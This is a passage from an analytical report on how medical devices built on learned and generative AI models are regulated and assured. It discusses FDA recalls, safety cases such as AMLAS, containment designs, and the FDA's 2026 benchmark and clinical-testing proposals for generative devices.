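About three-quarters of the recalls in the study of 691 devices concerned software. The examples given for each recalled device suggest that much of this was ordinary software. Two products could flip an image, which might lead a doctor to treat the wrong side of the body. Another could bring up a different patient's scan. Hardware faults included a cracked handle, a weak battery and grease that left marks on images of the head. Only one example mentioned software with low sensitivity.

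A recall's category may not reveal whether the fault was in the model or in the code around it. Lee and colleagues attributed 109 of their 182 recalls to "diagnostic or measurement errors", which a bad model can cause, but so can a flipped image. Most of the evidence from recalls may therefore concern the code around the model, where IEC 62304 works best. The recalls don't show that the standard failed there, because nobody knows how many similar faults it prevented.

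Errors by the model itself are less likely to lead to a report. American manufacturers must tell the FDA about deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, and hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused. Reporting is voluntary for doctors. These reports depend on somebody connecting the injury with the device. If the software fails to flag a collapsed lung on an X-ray, and the patient deteriorates while the X-ray waits in the routine queue, the staff will probably record that nobody had read it yet, not that the software had missed it.

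Suppose a hospital sees 1,000 pneumothoraces a year, and the model misses 10% of them. If ten radiologists share the work, each will come across a missed case about once every five weeks. If new X-ray machines then reduce the model's sensitivity from 90% to 80%, each will come across one about every two and a half weeks. The number of missed cases has doubled, but the radiologists may not notice. A single miss also doesn't clearly count as a malfunction. Michigan researchers compared the Epic sepsis model's warnings with patients' diagnoses, rather than relying on incident reports, and found that the model performed poorly.

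The number of reports is correspondingly small. The FDA had received 489, concerning 36 of the 691 devices: 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death. Ren and colleagues also searched safety notices from 18 European countries. They found no report or notice in either source for 22 of the 43 recalled devices. They may have missed some because product names differed. Even so, a lack of reports is weak evidence that a device works well.

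Where reports existed, problems with how people used the device affected 12 of the 43 recalled devices, slightly more than problems with the operation of the software. A hospital that left unflagged X-rays until the morning would create this kind of use problem.

Researchers also have no proper comparison group of similar devices made without a documented process, because American law requires design records for nearly all of these devices. About half of the 691 summaries mentioned an international safety standard, but comparing recalls of those devices with recalls of the rest would be a poor substitute. A manufacturer may follow a standard without mentioning it in the summary, and most of the standards mentioned were electrical or software standards of various kinds, not only IEC 62304. Windecker and colleagues point out that Europe has no dedicated public list of AI-enabled devices, so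 European data cannot fill the gap at present.

### Certifying the company

Between 2017 and 2022, the FDA tried an approach that relied even more on the developer. Its Software Precertification pilot began with nine companies, including Apple, Roche, Samsung and Verily. The agency planned to assess each company on patient safety, product quality, clinical responsibility, cybersecurity and whether it looked for problems before they caused harm. A company that did well could sell lower-risk software with a shorter FDA review or none, and would share data on how its products performed in use.

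The idea made some sense for software that changes every few weeks, because a company's habits change more slowly than its code. But it also assumed that good organisations make good products, which is doubtful for the pneumothorax model. Until 2019 few people knew that such a model could rely on chest drains, so a careful company with excellent records could easily have trained one that did.

In its final report, *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022), the FDA concluded that rapidly changing technologies could benefit from a new form of regulation, but that this would require a change in the law. The agency's existing powers did not let it replace its normal review of each device, and the pilot included only a small number of devices. The pilot therefore ended without showing whether a good appraisal predicts safe products.

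A somewhat larger pilot could not have shown this either. If each of the nine companies had sold three devices, and manufacturers recall about 5% of such devices, the FDA could have expected one or two recalls in total, too few to tell whether companies with better appraisals had safer products. The FDA would have needed a direct measure, such as each model's error rate in use.

### Does a good process make software dependable?

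This question is older than learned devices. In *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), a US National Academies committee chaired by Daniel Jackson argued that following a process is not enough to show that software is dependable. It said developers should state exactly what the software must do and produce evidence that it does. The committee still wanted a rigorous process, partly because test results are useless unless someone can show that the tested code is the code in the product. It also said there was too little reliable data on software failures to determine which methods work.

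Defenders of process standards can point to civil aviation. Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges in Certification for Aircraft Software*, noted that software approved under the aviation standard had a very good safety record, although it was hard to say why. A regulator that drops parts of the process might therefore remove whatever made it work. But the industry also has experienced engineers, thorough accident investigations and a strong incentive to avoid crashes, so the standard may be only partly responsible for the record.

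One comparison within aviation gives the defenders little support. The aviation standard has several levels, and the highest requires more testing than the next. *Software Static Code Analysis Lessons Learned* (German, 2003) describes a British examination of software in a military transport aircraft, which found little difference in remaining defects between code developed to these two levels. Because both levels involve a demanding process, this is evidence about the extra work at the highest level, not about the process as a whole.

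Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In each, a flight-control function repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to one faulty sensor. The software met its requirements, but the requirements were dangerous, like the wrong maximum in the pump's drug table.

For learned models, the committee has the better argument. Aviation's good record comes from software that can be checked against detailed requirements, and the pneumothorax model has no such requirements. Windecker and colleagues similarly doubt that rules about procedure can ensure good results for patients without rules about outcomes. The committee prefers an argument and evidence specific to each system, but that approach also has critics and would face the same shortage of data on how devices perform in use.

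### Monitoring after sale

The FDA began to address this shortage in September 2025, when it asked for public comment on how to measure the real-world performance of AI-enabled devices. Comments closed in December. In the 2026 appropriations law, signed in November 2025, Congress gave the agency 90 days to report on whether it needed new legal powers to oversee performance and patient safety once devices are in use. The report was due in February 2026. When the Congressional Research Service described the requirement in June, it did not mention whether the FDA had delivered the report. In 2024, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had already advised the FDA to identify the legal changes it needed.

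In an April 2026 letter, the FDA refused a petition to exempt radiology software from 510(k) review. The petition also covered triage software like the pneumothorax model, according to AuntMinnie's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* reports that the agency's reasons included variable performance, the risk of false results and the limits of monitoring after sale. The agency evidently did not trust current monitoring to catch problems that a review before sale would have caught. The decision may not be final, because the FDA log lists another notice on the same exemption in September.

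Later steps have been preparatory. In August the FDA (2026) asked for views on monitoring, among other topics, in a discussion paper about generative devices. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that AI is also among the agency's priorities for new guidance in fiscal year 2027. None of these steps requires the manufacturer of the pneumothorax model to measure its sensitivity in the hospitals that use it.

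Such monitoring would take relatively little work for this device, because a radiologist eventually reads every X-ray. The hospital in the earlier example could compare the device's flags with the radiologists' reports. It would see about 250 pneumothoraces every three months, and could expect the device to miss about 25 of them if its sensitivity was still 90%, or 50 if it had fallen to 80%. An alarm set at 40 misses would detect such a fall about 95% of the time, and would go off by chance in well under 1% of quarters.

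A fall in sensitivity is harder to detect in a smaller group of patients. If 100 of the 250 patients had no chest drain, and the sensitivity for them fell from 81% to 71%, an equally strict alarm would detect the fall from one quarter's data well under half the time. The hospital would also have to record who had a drain. It would still not count faint cases that both the model and the radiologists missed.

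Pooling results from many hospitals would largely solve the problem of having too few cases. Lee and colleagues suggest that clearances lapse unless the manufacturer supplies confirmatory data. If 20 hospitals each saw 1,000 pneumothoraces a year, the manufacturer could measure overall sensitivity to within about half a percentage point after one year, far more precisely than in most tests before sale. The result would come too late for patients whose pneumothorax the model missed in that first year. Pooling would also depend on hospitals sharing their results, and the FDA regulates device manufacturers, not hospitals.

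## Can a safety argument do what a required process cannot?

The National Academies committee wanted developers to produce evidence that their system is dependable. Developers usually present this evidence in an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers often call it a safety case when it deals only with safety. The FDA advocates assurance cases for medical devices, according to *Automatic Instantiation of Assurance Cases from Patterns Using Large Language Models* (2024).

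### Claims, evidence and assumptions

An assurance case starts with a top claim. The author divides it into smaller claims until each is narrow enough to support with evidence, such as a test report, and explains why the smaller claims add up to the larger one. The author also states what the argument assumes. A very short case for the pneumothorax model might look like this:

- Top claim: the model is safe enough to reorder a radiologist's list of adult frontal chest X-rays.
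  - Sub-claim: it finds enough of the collapsed lungs that need urgent treatment. Evidence: a test on 400 patients without a chest drain.
  - Sub-claim: it works on the X-ray machines of the hospitals that will use it. Evidence: test results for each type of machine.
  - Sub-claim: a patient it misses waits only slightly longer than before. Evidence: a trial of the reordered list in two hospitals.
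- Assumption: radiologists read every unflagged X-ray on the same day.

If a hospital starts leaving unflagged X-rays until the morning, the assumption becomes false, and a reader of the safety case can see that the claim about waiting times no longer holds, which the manufacturer's IEC 62304 records would not show.

Compliance with a standard also depends on an argument, but the manufacturer does not have to write it. Salay and Czarnecki summarise the argument behind ISO 26262, the car industry's standard, as the single principle that developing software with enough rigour reduces the risk from software failure to an acceptable level. This principle was accepted for every product when the standard was written, so an assessor mainly checks whether the manufacturer did the required work. This saves effort for software like the pump's, where the principle is plausible. The principle is doubtful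 for the pneumothorax model, but compliance does not require anyone to defend it.

The two approaches can be combined. ISO 26262 calls for a safety case, in which the manufacturer lists the hazards and argues that it followed the standard's steps with adequate rigour. An assurance case can also include process records as part of its evidence.

### AMLAS, stage by stage

The best-known method for building such a case for a learned model is AMLAS, from the University of York. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages, each ending with a template argument for the team to fill in. *Ergo, SMIRK is safe* applies AMLAS to an emergency brake that detects pedestrians, and counts 34 items of evidence produced by the whole method.

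In the first stage, scoping, the team starts with the hazards of the whole system and decides what the model must do to control them. It writes this requirement without mentioning machine learning. For the pneumothorax device, the requirement might be that missed cases cause no more than one serious injury in 25,000 X-rays. The team also describes the hospitals and machines the device is for, and how closely clinicians will check its output.

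In the second stage, the team turns this into requirements for the model. Hawkins and colleagues always ask for performance and robustness requirements, and tie both to the outputs that matter for safety. For performance, the arithmetic of the earlier risk analysis runs backwards. Suppose again that 2% of X-rays show a pneumothorax, that 60% of those patients have a chest drain, and that a missed case leads to serious injury once in 1,000 with a drain and once in 20 without. If the model misses a share m₁ of the cases with a drain and m₂ of those without, the risk per X-ray is:

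0.02 × (0.6 × m₁ × 0.001 + 0.4 × m₂ × 0.05)

The model stays within the limit of one injury in 25,000 X-rays if it finds at least 91% of the cases without a drain and two-thirds of those with one. A target of 95% overall would not be enough, because a model could reach it by finding every case with a drain and 87.5% of the others, and still cause one injury in 20,000 X-rays. Under IEC 62304, a manufacturer could have chosen 95% only because a competitor advertised it.

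Robustness requirements specify the conditions under which the model must maintain its performance. Hawkins and colleagues suggest listing how the inputs can vary, for example because of differences between patients, outside conditions, or known weaknesses of the equipment. For chest X-rays, the list would include portable machines and patients who are turned relative to the beam. Experts then review all the requirements, or the team simulates a system that meets them. A simulated X-ray queue could show how long missed patients would wait.

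The third stage deals with data, which must be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. The team might require images from each type of machine in use and a minimum number of untreated patients. Accuracy depends heavily on how experts settle disagreements about labels. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study of retinal images in which the same model made 30% fewer errors when three specialists resolved their disagreements instead of taking a majority vote.

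In the fourth stage, the team trains several candidate models, compares them on internal test data, and records why it chose the final model's type, settings and threshold. In the fifth, people sufficiently independent of the developers check the chosen model against every requirement, using data the developers have never seen.

These checks can include mathematical proofs, but for images the proofs have limited practical meaning. Hawkins and colleagues point out that proving that a network tolerates tiny changes to each pixel of one image shows little about how well it works in rain. Such a proof would show equally little about how well the pneumothorax model works on a patient lying at an angle.

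In the last stage, deployment, the team installs the model in the wider system and tests it in realistic situations. It can, for example, run the model silently in a hospital without changing patient care. The team also predicts the model's likely errors, designs the system to tolerate them, and arranges to monitor whether its assumptions still hold. After a bad result at any stage, the team may return to an earlier one. For instance, if the model misses too many cases on portable machines, the team may need more images from those machines or a different requirement.

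### From "meets its requirements" to "safe"

The top claim in AMLAS is that the model satisfies the safety requirements given to it, in the environment the team has described. This is narrower than claiming that the model is safe. AMLAS assumes those requirements are correct, and a separate case for the whole system has to support that assumption.

The limit of one injury in 25,000 X-rays also comes from outside. Hawkins and colleagues suggest basing such limits on an existing system's performance, on standards, or on the views of experts and users. The other inputs need judgement too. If one in ten missed patients without a drain came to serious harm, rather than one in 20, a model that only just met its requirements would cause about one injury in every 13,000 X-rays, even though the team would still have evidence for every claim about the model.

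The team also has to judge whether the data are sufficient and the tests broad enough. It must justify these judgements in writing, so a reviewer at least knows what to question. Hawkins and colleagues accept that people expect more of a model than they can write down, and that even a credible set of requirements is very hard to formalise when a system has to work in an open environment. AMLAS makes the team explain why its substitutes for the missing specification are good enough, but it does not supply that specification.

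The people who write the safety argument for a device usually want the device to go on sale, so they may look mainly for evidence that it is safe. This has happened with conventional systems. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people aboard died. The official inquiry by Charles Haddon-Cave found that many people involved in its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, because it had flown for 30 years.

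One remedy is to have someone else search for "defeaters", reasons a claim could be false even though the evidence for it is genuine. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) cites several attempts to automate parts of this work, some with large language models. One defeater for the pneumothorax model is that most patients in the test already had a drain. Before 2019, probably no reviewer would have raised it. An independent search therefore helps more with wishful thinking than with problems nobody yet knows to look for.

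Reviewers also lack a standard way to measure how convincing a safety argument is. An assessor can check whether a required document exists, but two competent reviewers may disagree about whether an argument is convincing. *A PRISMA-Driven Bibliometric Analysis of the Scientific Literature on Assurance Case Patterns* (2024) leaves a measure of confidence in such arguments to future research.

Defenders of safety arguments can answer that compliance is clearly measurable but measures the wrong thing, which is how fully the manufacturer did the prescribed work. A better answer would be to set the test method and minimum result for the most important claims, as a standard for a single task could do. Reviewers would then need their own judgement only for the other claims.

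### AMLAS in health care

NHS Digital, which then ran technology for the health service in England, examined AMLAS with two manufacturers of medical devices that use learned models. *Review of the AMLAS Methodology for Application in Healthcare* (2022) reports that both had inferred safety from performance figures and had not worked down from the hazards of the whole system. AMLAS adds most at that missing step. The review found AMLAS suitable for health care if manufacturers were given supplementary guidance, and noted that it does not cover use after deployment.

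Two manufacturers are too few to show how common the problem is. The University of York describes the project more favourably, saying it showed that AMLAS aligns closely with what manufacturers already do. That description is hard to reconcile with the earlier finding. Ibrahim Habli co-wrote both AMLAS and the review, so the review was not fully independent.

NHS Digital's *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning*, last edited in 2023, warns that a high-performing model is not necessarily safe, especially for rare forms of a disease. The guidance recommends involving clinicians from the hazard analysis onwards and adding a requirement about changes in the data after release. It also tells manufacturers and hospitals to agree on who will monitor the model.

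In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) applied AMLAS to the AI Clinician, a research model that recommends doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for patients with sepsis in intensive care. Doctors disagree on the best doses, so the team could not write a requirement for correct treatment. But it could define four plainly dangerous decisions, such as giving the maximum dose of vasopressors to a patient whose blood pressure is already high.

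The team then retrained the model with a penalty for these decisions and compared it with the original model and with what doctors had done, using hospital records with 984,269 decision points.

| Who decided | Dangerous decisions | Change from doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 21,489 | – |
| Original model | 20,079 | 6% fewer |
| Retrained model | 18,929 | 12% fewer |

This is a good example of deriving a requirement from a hazard, but the retrained model still recommended most of the dangerous decisions. The comparison with doctors is also uncertain, because some of their decisions may have been reasonable. The team suggests that doctors may have tolerated low blood pressure in patients who were otherwise fairly well. The study used old records, so it did not show whether patients would do better.

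AMLAS also did not fit the AI Clinician exactly, because Hawkins and colleagues wrote it mainly for models that learn from labelled examples, and the AI Clinician learned from rewards and penalties (reinforcement learning). *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) has since extended the method to reinforcement learning.

### Lessons from cars and aircraft

The most detailed count of how much of a process standard does not apply to learned software comes from the car industry. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) counted 75 software techniques in the standard, 34 of them for individual units of software. About 40% of those 34 did not apply to learned models at all. One example is a rule against using the same variable name for different purposes, which has no equivalent for a model's weights.

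A year later, Salay and Czarnecki went through the standard's software requirements item by item and counted 83 methods. In this assessment, they estimated that a missing specification rules out about half of the verification and testing methods. They also estimated the effect of a second obstacle, which is that nobody can interpret the model.

| Obstacle | Verification methods still usable | Testing methods still usable |
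|---|---|---|
| No specification | 50% | 52% |
| Nobody can interpret the model | 26% | 97% |

Both obstacles apply to the pneumothorax model, so at most about a quarter of the verification methods and half of the testing methods would remain. These figures do not measure how many faults each method finds, but they show why the remaining evidence comes mostly from tests.

Salay and Czarnecki then proposed new requirements to fill the gaps. A developer would first have to show that conventional code could not perform the task. Every feature the model uses would have to be causally related to its output, and someone would have to analyse why the model passed or failed its tests.

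The last of these requirements would help most with chest drains, because a model that correctly flags a collapsed lung by detecting the drain has passed the test for the wrong reason. It is less clear that the causal requirement would help. A collapsed lung is the reason for inserting the drain, so the drain is causally related to the diagnosis, even though it is useless for finding untreated patients. Both requirements also depend on being able to interpret the model to some extent, and the difficulty of doing so is one of the two obstacles.

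Salay and Czarnecki also conclude that, under ISO 26262, developers have to carefully assess every failure on the test set. For the pneumothorax model, this would mean a radiologist looking at all 100 missed cases, which is how Oakden-Rayner's team noticed the drains. A medical standard could easily adopt this rule.

The car industry has since added ISO/PAS 8800, a specification on the safety of AI in road vehicles, published in December 2024. It covers AI safety requirements, data, testing and monitoring in use, and includes guidance on building an assurance argument. It therefore combines a prescribed process with an explicit argument, and leaves manufacturers to justify their own performance targets.

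Aviation has moved more slowly. SAE International, an American engineering association, and EUROCAE, its European counterpart for aviation equipment, set up a joint committee in 2019. Its first document, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, examined how and why existing standards cannot be used reliably for AI. The committee has since been working on a standard for learned components, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324.

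SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) went out for comment as a draft in August 2025, with publication targeted for June 2026. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* still listed it as a draft, due on 31 December, with supporting documents to follow in mid-2027. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) describes it as a process standard, so aviation is adapting its traditional approach to learned models. If an industry with long experience of certifying software needs seven years to do this, the slow progress on IEC 62304 is less surprising.

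### Putting the specification outside the model

Festor and colleagues tried to train the AI Clinician not to make dangerous decisions. It still made 18,929, all of which a conventional program could have caught, because each of the four types is defined by a few numbers. One is a vasopressor dose above 0.65 micrograms per kilogram per minute when mean arterial pressure is above 95 millimetres of mercury. The program would have to alert a doctor rather than block the dose, because some patients, such as those with a brain injury, may need high blood pressure.

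In this approach, called containment, the manufacturer completely specifies the parts around the model but not the model itself. Containment works when safe behaviour is easier to specify than correct behaviour. For example, doctors can name some doses that are almost always wrong for sepsis, even though nobody can fully specify the right treatment.

Salay and Czarnecki describe a similar solution for cars. A programmer cannot define "pedestrian" but can define "obstacle within ten metres", given suitable sensors, and a car that stops for every obstacle also stops for every pedestrian. The solution fails if the car cannot avoid hitting one of two obstacles, because it must then identify which one is a person.

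Conventional code could help contain the model in the pneumothorax device by restricting its inputs, for example by rejecting X-rays of children or images from an untested type of machine. A monitor can also compare each image statistically with the training data and warn the radiologist if it looks unusual. Choosing the threshold for "unusual" again takes judgement, since a strict one would produce many needless warnings.

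A conventional rule applied after the model's output can limit the consequences of a mistake. The rule that moves any X-ray to the top of the list after two hours does this without having to detect collapsed lungs. It also lowers the detection rate the model needs. Version A from the earlier risk analysis finds 96% of cases with a drain and 81% of those without. On its own, it would exceed the limit of one injury in 25,000 X-rays, but it would stay within the limit if the rule halved the chance that a missed patient comes to serious harm.

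The third place is the clinician, who can reject a false alarm after looking at the image. Salay and colleagues warn that people who rely on automation may stop paying attention or lose the skill to step in, which can cause harm even if nothing malfunctions. *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* (Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp, 2026) lists both excessive trust in the software and unjustified distrust of it as hazards.

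Hagiwara and colleagues also rate AMLAS as "minimal" in how explicitly it models the interaction between clinicians and AI, and give their own chosen method the top rating. AMLAS tells teams to consider excessive trust when they set requirements, but offers no detailed way to analyse it. A manufacturer that relies on clinicians as a safeguard would therefore need another method, and a test with real users, to support that part of its safety case.

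Even an attentive clinician cannot catch an error in a finding that nobody checks. Suppose a patient has a chest X-ray to check the position of a feeding tube, and the software reports that the tube is in place and that there is no pneumothorax (collapsed lung). A nurse confirms the tube's position and starts feeding, and no radiologist reads the image. If the lung has collapsed, none of the safeguards will catch the error. The input checks accept the image because it is an ordinary X-ray of an adult. "No pneumothorax" is a permitted output, and a program could detect that it was wrong only by recognising a collapsed lung itself.

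The pneumothorax device would have the same weakness if hospitals stopped reading unflagged X-rays. If 2% of X-rays showed a pneumothorax (collapsed lung), and the model missed 10% of those and flagged 10% of those without one, about one in 440 unflagged X-rays would contain a missed case. A hospital could have radiologists read a random tenth of the unflagged X-rays. Over time, this would give a fair estimate of how often the model missed a pneumothorax, but about 90% of the patients it missed would still go home undiagnosed.

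## Can any of this be applied to generative models?

The pneumothorax model can only flag an X-ray or leave it in the queue. A generative model, such as the large language model behind a chatbot, produces open-ended output such as text. Aidoc and a subsidiary of Radiology Partners are each developing generative software that interprets chest X-rays and drafts the radiologist's report, according to MedTech Dive. ISO's new guidance on risk management for learned models does not apply to generative ones, so their makers have even fewer published rules to follow.

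### Why open-ended output is harder to test

Suppose a generative model drafts reports on an X-ray that shows a small pneumothorax at the top of the right lung. "Small right apical pneumothorax" and "thin rim of air above the right lung" are both correct. "No large pneumothorax" is also true, but it could falsely reassure a hurried doctor. A tester can't grade these drafts by checking them against a one-word label, so an expert has to judge each one, and experts may disagree.

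Inputs are open-ended too. If a device asks a patient ten questions and each has five possible answers, there are nearly 10 million possible conversations, even if every patient uses the same words. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that the FDA accepts the range may be too large for its usual method of testing a representative sample of inputs and outputs. Users can also ask for things the manufacturer never intended. A doctor might ask the report writer which antibiotic to prescribe, and it might answer.

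The report writer can produce a different draft each time it is given the same X-ray. Suppose it mentions 900 of 1,000 pneumothoraces when a tester runs each X-ray once. It might miss the same 100 patients on every run, or it might miss each of the 1,000 patients one time in ten. Running every X-ray twice and keeping any pneumothorax that either draft mentions would cut the misses from 100 to about 10 in the second case, but would not help in the first. The tester can only distinguish the two cases by running the X-rays repeatedly, which gives the experts many more drafts to read.

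Finally, few device makers train a large language model themselves. Many build on a foundation model, a general-purpose model that another company trained and may change at any time.

### The FDA's risk grid

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on these problems, with 26 questions for the public. It is not draft or final guidance and proposes no policy change. According to the agency's page on the paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the paper also does not address whether the FDA already has the legal powers it would need.

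The paper begins with a grid for judging risk. One axis covers what a function does and how independently, and the other covers how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists four levels of activity:

- The function gives information without directing anyone, such as a score for the risk of future heart disease.
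- It directs an action, such as a strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care.
- It takes an action under a clinician's supervision.
- It takes an action by itself.

More independence generally means more risk, but the consequences of a device's actions can matter more. A device that prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat acts alone, yet the FDA rates it as lower risk than one that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. Devices that only give advice can also be high-risk. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives the agency's examples of telling someone with chest pain whether to go to hospital and telling a patient how to adjust long-acting insulin. Innolitics is a consultancy that prepares FDA submissions for manufacturers.

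The FDA would judge these levels by substance, so an instruction would still count as an instruction if the device added "talk to your doctor." A conversation that starts with general information may also end up directing the patient. Functions for patients may rank higher than functions for doctors, because patients are less able to spot a wrong answer. The FDA would also count both missed emergencies and unnecessary referrals as errors. If 20 of 1,000 callers need emergency care, a device that sends all 1,000 to hospital catches every emergency but sends 980 people there unnecessarily.

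In *Regulating a Moving Target*, an FDA Law Blog article, Lenz (2026) compares the grid to ISO 14971, with independence in place of probability, because less oversight makes harm from a wrong output more likely. The comparison is only partly right, because a report-writing model that misses 1% of collapsed lungs would occupy the same place on the grid as one that misses 20%. Like the safety classes in IEC 62304, the grid can help decide how much evidence a manufacturer needs, but it cannot show whether the device is acceptable.

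Even for that purpose it is unfinished. The law firm Covington notes in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) that the FDA has not specified how much evidence each part of the grid would require, how the grid relates to device classes I to III, or which generative functions count as medical devices.

### Ten elements of a benchmark

The FDA is considering a two-stage "competency-based" approach to reviewing devices before sale. The first stage, benchmarking, means running the device on large sets of prepared cases outside the clinic. The agency would test the finished device, with its instructions, filters and user interface, because a foundation model's own scores are weak evidence about a product built around it. The table is based on Innolitics' account of the ten elements.

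| Group | Element | What a test would look for |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising emergencies | How soon the device raises the alarm as a conversation develops, and whether it does so needlessly |
| Safety | Staying within scope | Whether users can talk it into other tasks; refusing proper requests also counts as failure |
| Safety | Admitting uncertainty | False confidence about disputed or outdated information |
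| Clinical proficiency | Knowledge | Current guidelines, drug interactions, special groups of patients |
| Clinical proficiency | Gathering and analysing information | Follow-up questions, overlooked diagnoses, conclusions reached too early |
| Clinical proficiency | Calculation | Doses by weight or kidney function, unit conversions, implausible values |
| Clinical proficiency | Communication | Wording that patients understand, pressure on the user, excessive trust |
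| Generalisability | Robustness | Changes in the answer when testers repeat, reword or reorder the same case |
| Generalisability | Subgroups | Results by demographic group, dialect, accent and literacy |
| Agentic conduct | Acting in several steps | Safe planning, noticing errors in other software, human checks before irreversible actions |

The last element applies only to agentic devices, which plan and carry out a series of steps themselves. The manufacturer would choose whichever of the other elements suit the device's intended use and risk, and set the methods, scoring and acceptance criteria in advance.

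The list is a good guide to what can go wrong, and several elements resemble the partial rules that a manufacturer could write for the pneumothorax model. But it would not necessarily expose a report-writing device that relied on chest drains to detect pneumothorax. That device could score well on guideline knowledge and communication, perform equally well across dialects and age groups, and still miss untreated patients. A single overall score would make such failures even harder to see, because a device that scored 100% on nine elements and 50% on recognising emergencies would average 95%.

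The FDA also recognises problems with public benchmarks. A foundation model may have seen the questions during training, many models may score so high that the test no longer separates them, and the cases may not resemble real patients. According to the law firm WSGR, the agency raises the possibility of independent organisations keeping secret test sets as one remedy.

Marking thousands of free-text answers takes a lot of expert time, so manufacturers would like to use another language model as the judge. The FDA does not rule this out but would expect the judge to be independent of both the manufacturer and the model's developer. Suppose a model that drafts reports makes a serious error in 100 of 10,000 drafts, and the judge classifies 95% of good and bad drafts correctly. It would flag 95 of the bad drafts and 495 good ones. Counting every flagged draft as an error would give an error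 rate of 5.9%, when the true rate is 1%. But if doctors reviewed the 590 flagged drafts, they would find 95 of the 100 errors with about a seventeenth of the reading. The judge would catch fewer errors if it tended to overlook the same ones the drafting model makes, which might well happen if the two models were trained on similar text.

### Five kinds of clinical confirmation

In the second stage, the manufacturer would check the device under real or realistic conditions. The FDA describes five methods, in rising order of rigour and patient exposure:

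- Retrospective evaluation uses stored data from real patients.
- In shadow deployment, the device runs in a working hospital but the staff treating the patients do not see its output.
- Standardised patient interactions use trained actors.
- In clinician adjudication, doctors judge the device's output on real cases.
- A prospective study follows patients from the start, and may assign them to the device at random.

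Not every device would need a prospective study, but for the report-writing model, the first two methods would leave out the radiologist, who is the person most likely to catch a mistake or let it through. A radiologist who has read 50 good drafts in a row may sign the next one without looking closely. The FDA recognises that the clinician and the device may sometimes need to be measured together.

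It also has to decide what to compare them with. Outputs without a single correct answer could be compared with the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians or with "a median clinician in practice". Both could be lenient standards for chest X-rays, because even specialists miss many of the pneumothoraces that CT reveals. A model that writes X-ray reports could match the specialists while missing just as many, and a panel that read the same X-rays might not notice. For this finding at least, CT would be a much better comparison. WSGR reports that the FDA also asks whether to compare some devices with the care patients would otherwise get, such as a long wait for a specialist. This would be fairer to a device for a hospital with no radiologist at night, but a manufacturer could then use poor existing care to justify a poor device.

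### Does passing an exam predict good care?

The FDA bases its approach on an analogy with doctors. No examiner can test a medical student on every patient the student will meet, so students sit exams, practise under supervision and face further checks later. A device with open-ended inputs likewise cannot be tested on every input. The agency cites two recent papers that call generative AI too broad, adaptive and opaque for the current device rules and propose something closer to a medical licence.

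Exams work for doctors partly because human abilities tend to go together. A candidate who can calculate a child's dose from weight and kidney function can almost certainly read the label on the bottle, so the examiner doesn't need to test that. Candidates have also spent years in classrooms and on wards, where other people would probably have noticed strange behaviour.

Models may show a similar pattern, with those that score higher in one subject often scoring higher in others. But this mainly helps to rank models. An examiner needs to know that a device that passes the tested tasks will also manage untested ones, including tasks that would be trivial for a person. The FDA's robustness element suggests that the agency does not assume this of devices, whereas doctors are not tested on whether they change a diagnosis when the same facts arrive in a different order.

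Real users are a further complication. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain short medical scenarios and asked which conditions might explain them and where to seek care. On their own, three language models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than control participants, who used whatever sources they liked. Users often gave the models incomplete information and did not always recognise the right suggestion in the replies.

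Those models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. But they evidently had most of the knowledge they needed, so a higher score on a knowledge exam alone would not have closed the gap. This strongly supports the FDA's second stage, particularly for devices that patients use alone. Actors who know their medical history and describe it clearly might also make a device look better than it is.

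A device can also reach far more patients than a doctor. A doctor with a gap in training might see a few thousand patients a year, and colleagues may notice the gap. A device with the same gap could give the same bad advice in hundreds of hospitals. An exam that is strict enough for one doctor may therefore be too lenient for a device.

In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation whose members include device makers and developers of foundation models, rejects the idea of general competency. It asks the FDA to test specific tasks, such as gathering a patient's history or recognising when to call for help, under the conditions of intended use. The FDA would also choose its tests by intended use, so the two disagree less than it seems. But the Chamber is right to distrust the term "competency". A hospital that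 reads "competent in chest radiology" might assume skills that nobody tested, whereas "found 93% of large pneumothoraces in 600 patients" describes only a tested skill.

### Where would the acceptance criteria come from?

Lenz raises a more basic objection. Under the FDA's quality rules, a manufacturer derives its acceptance criteria from design inputs, the written requirements for the device. The discussion paper covers the standards a generative device should meet but does not explain how to write the inputs behind them. Lenz says this question should arguably come before any discussion of risk or testing, and adds that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially verification and validation under new names.

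If so, the missing specification is a harder problem for generative models. A requirement such as "the draft shall be clinically appropriate" provides neither an exact expected result to test against, as the pump's limit did, nor a measurable target like the pneumothorax model's.

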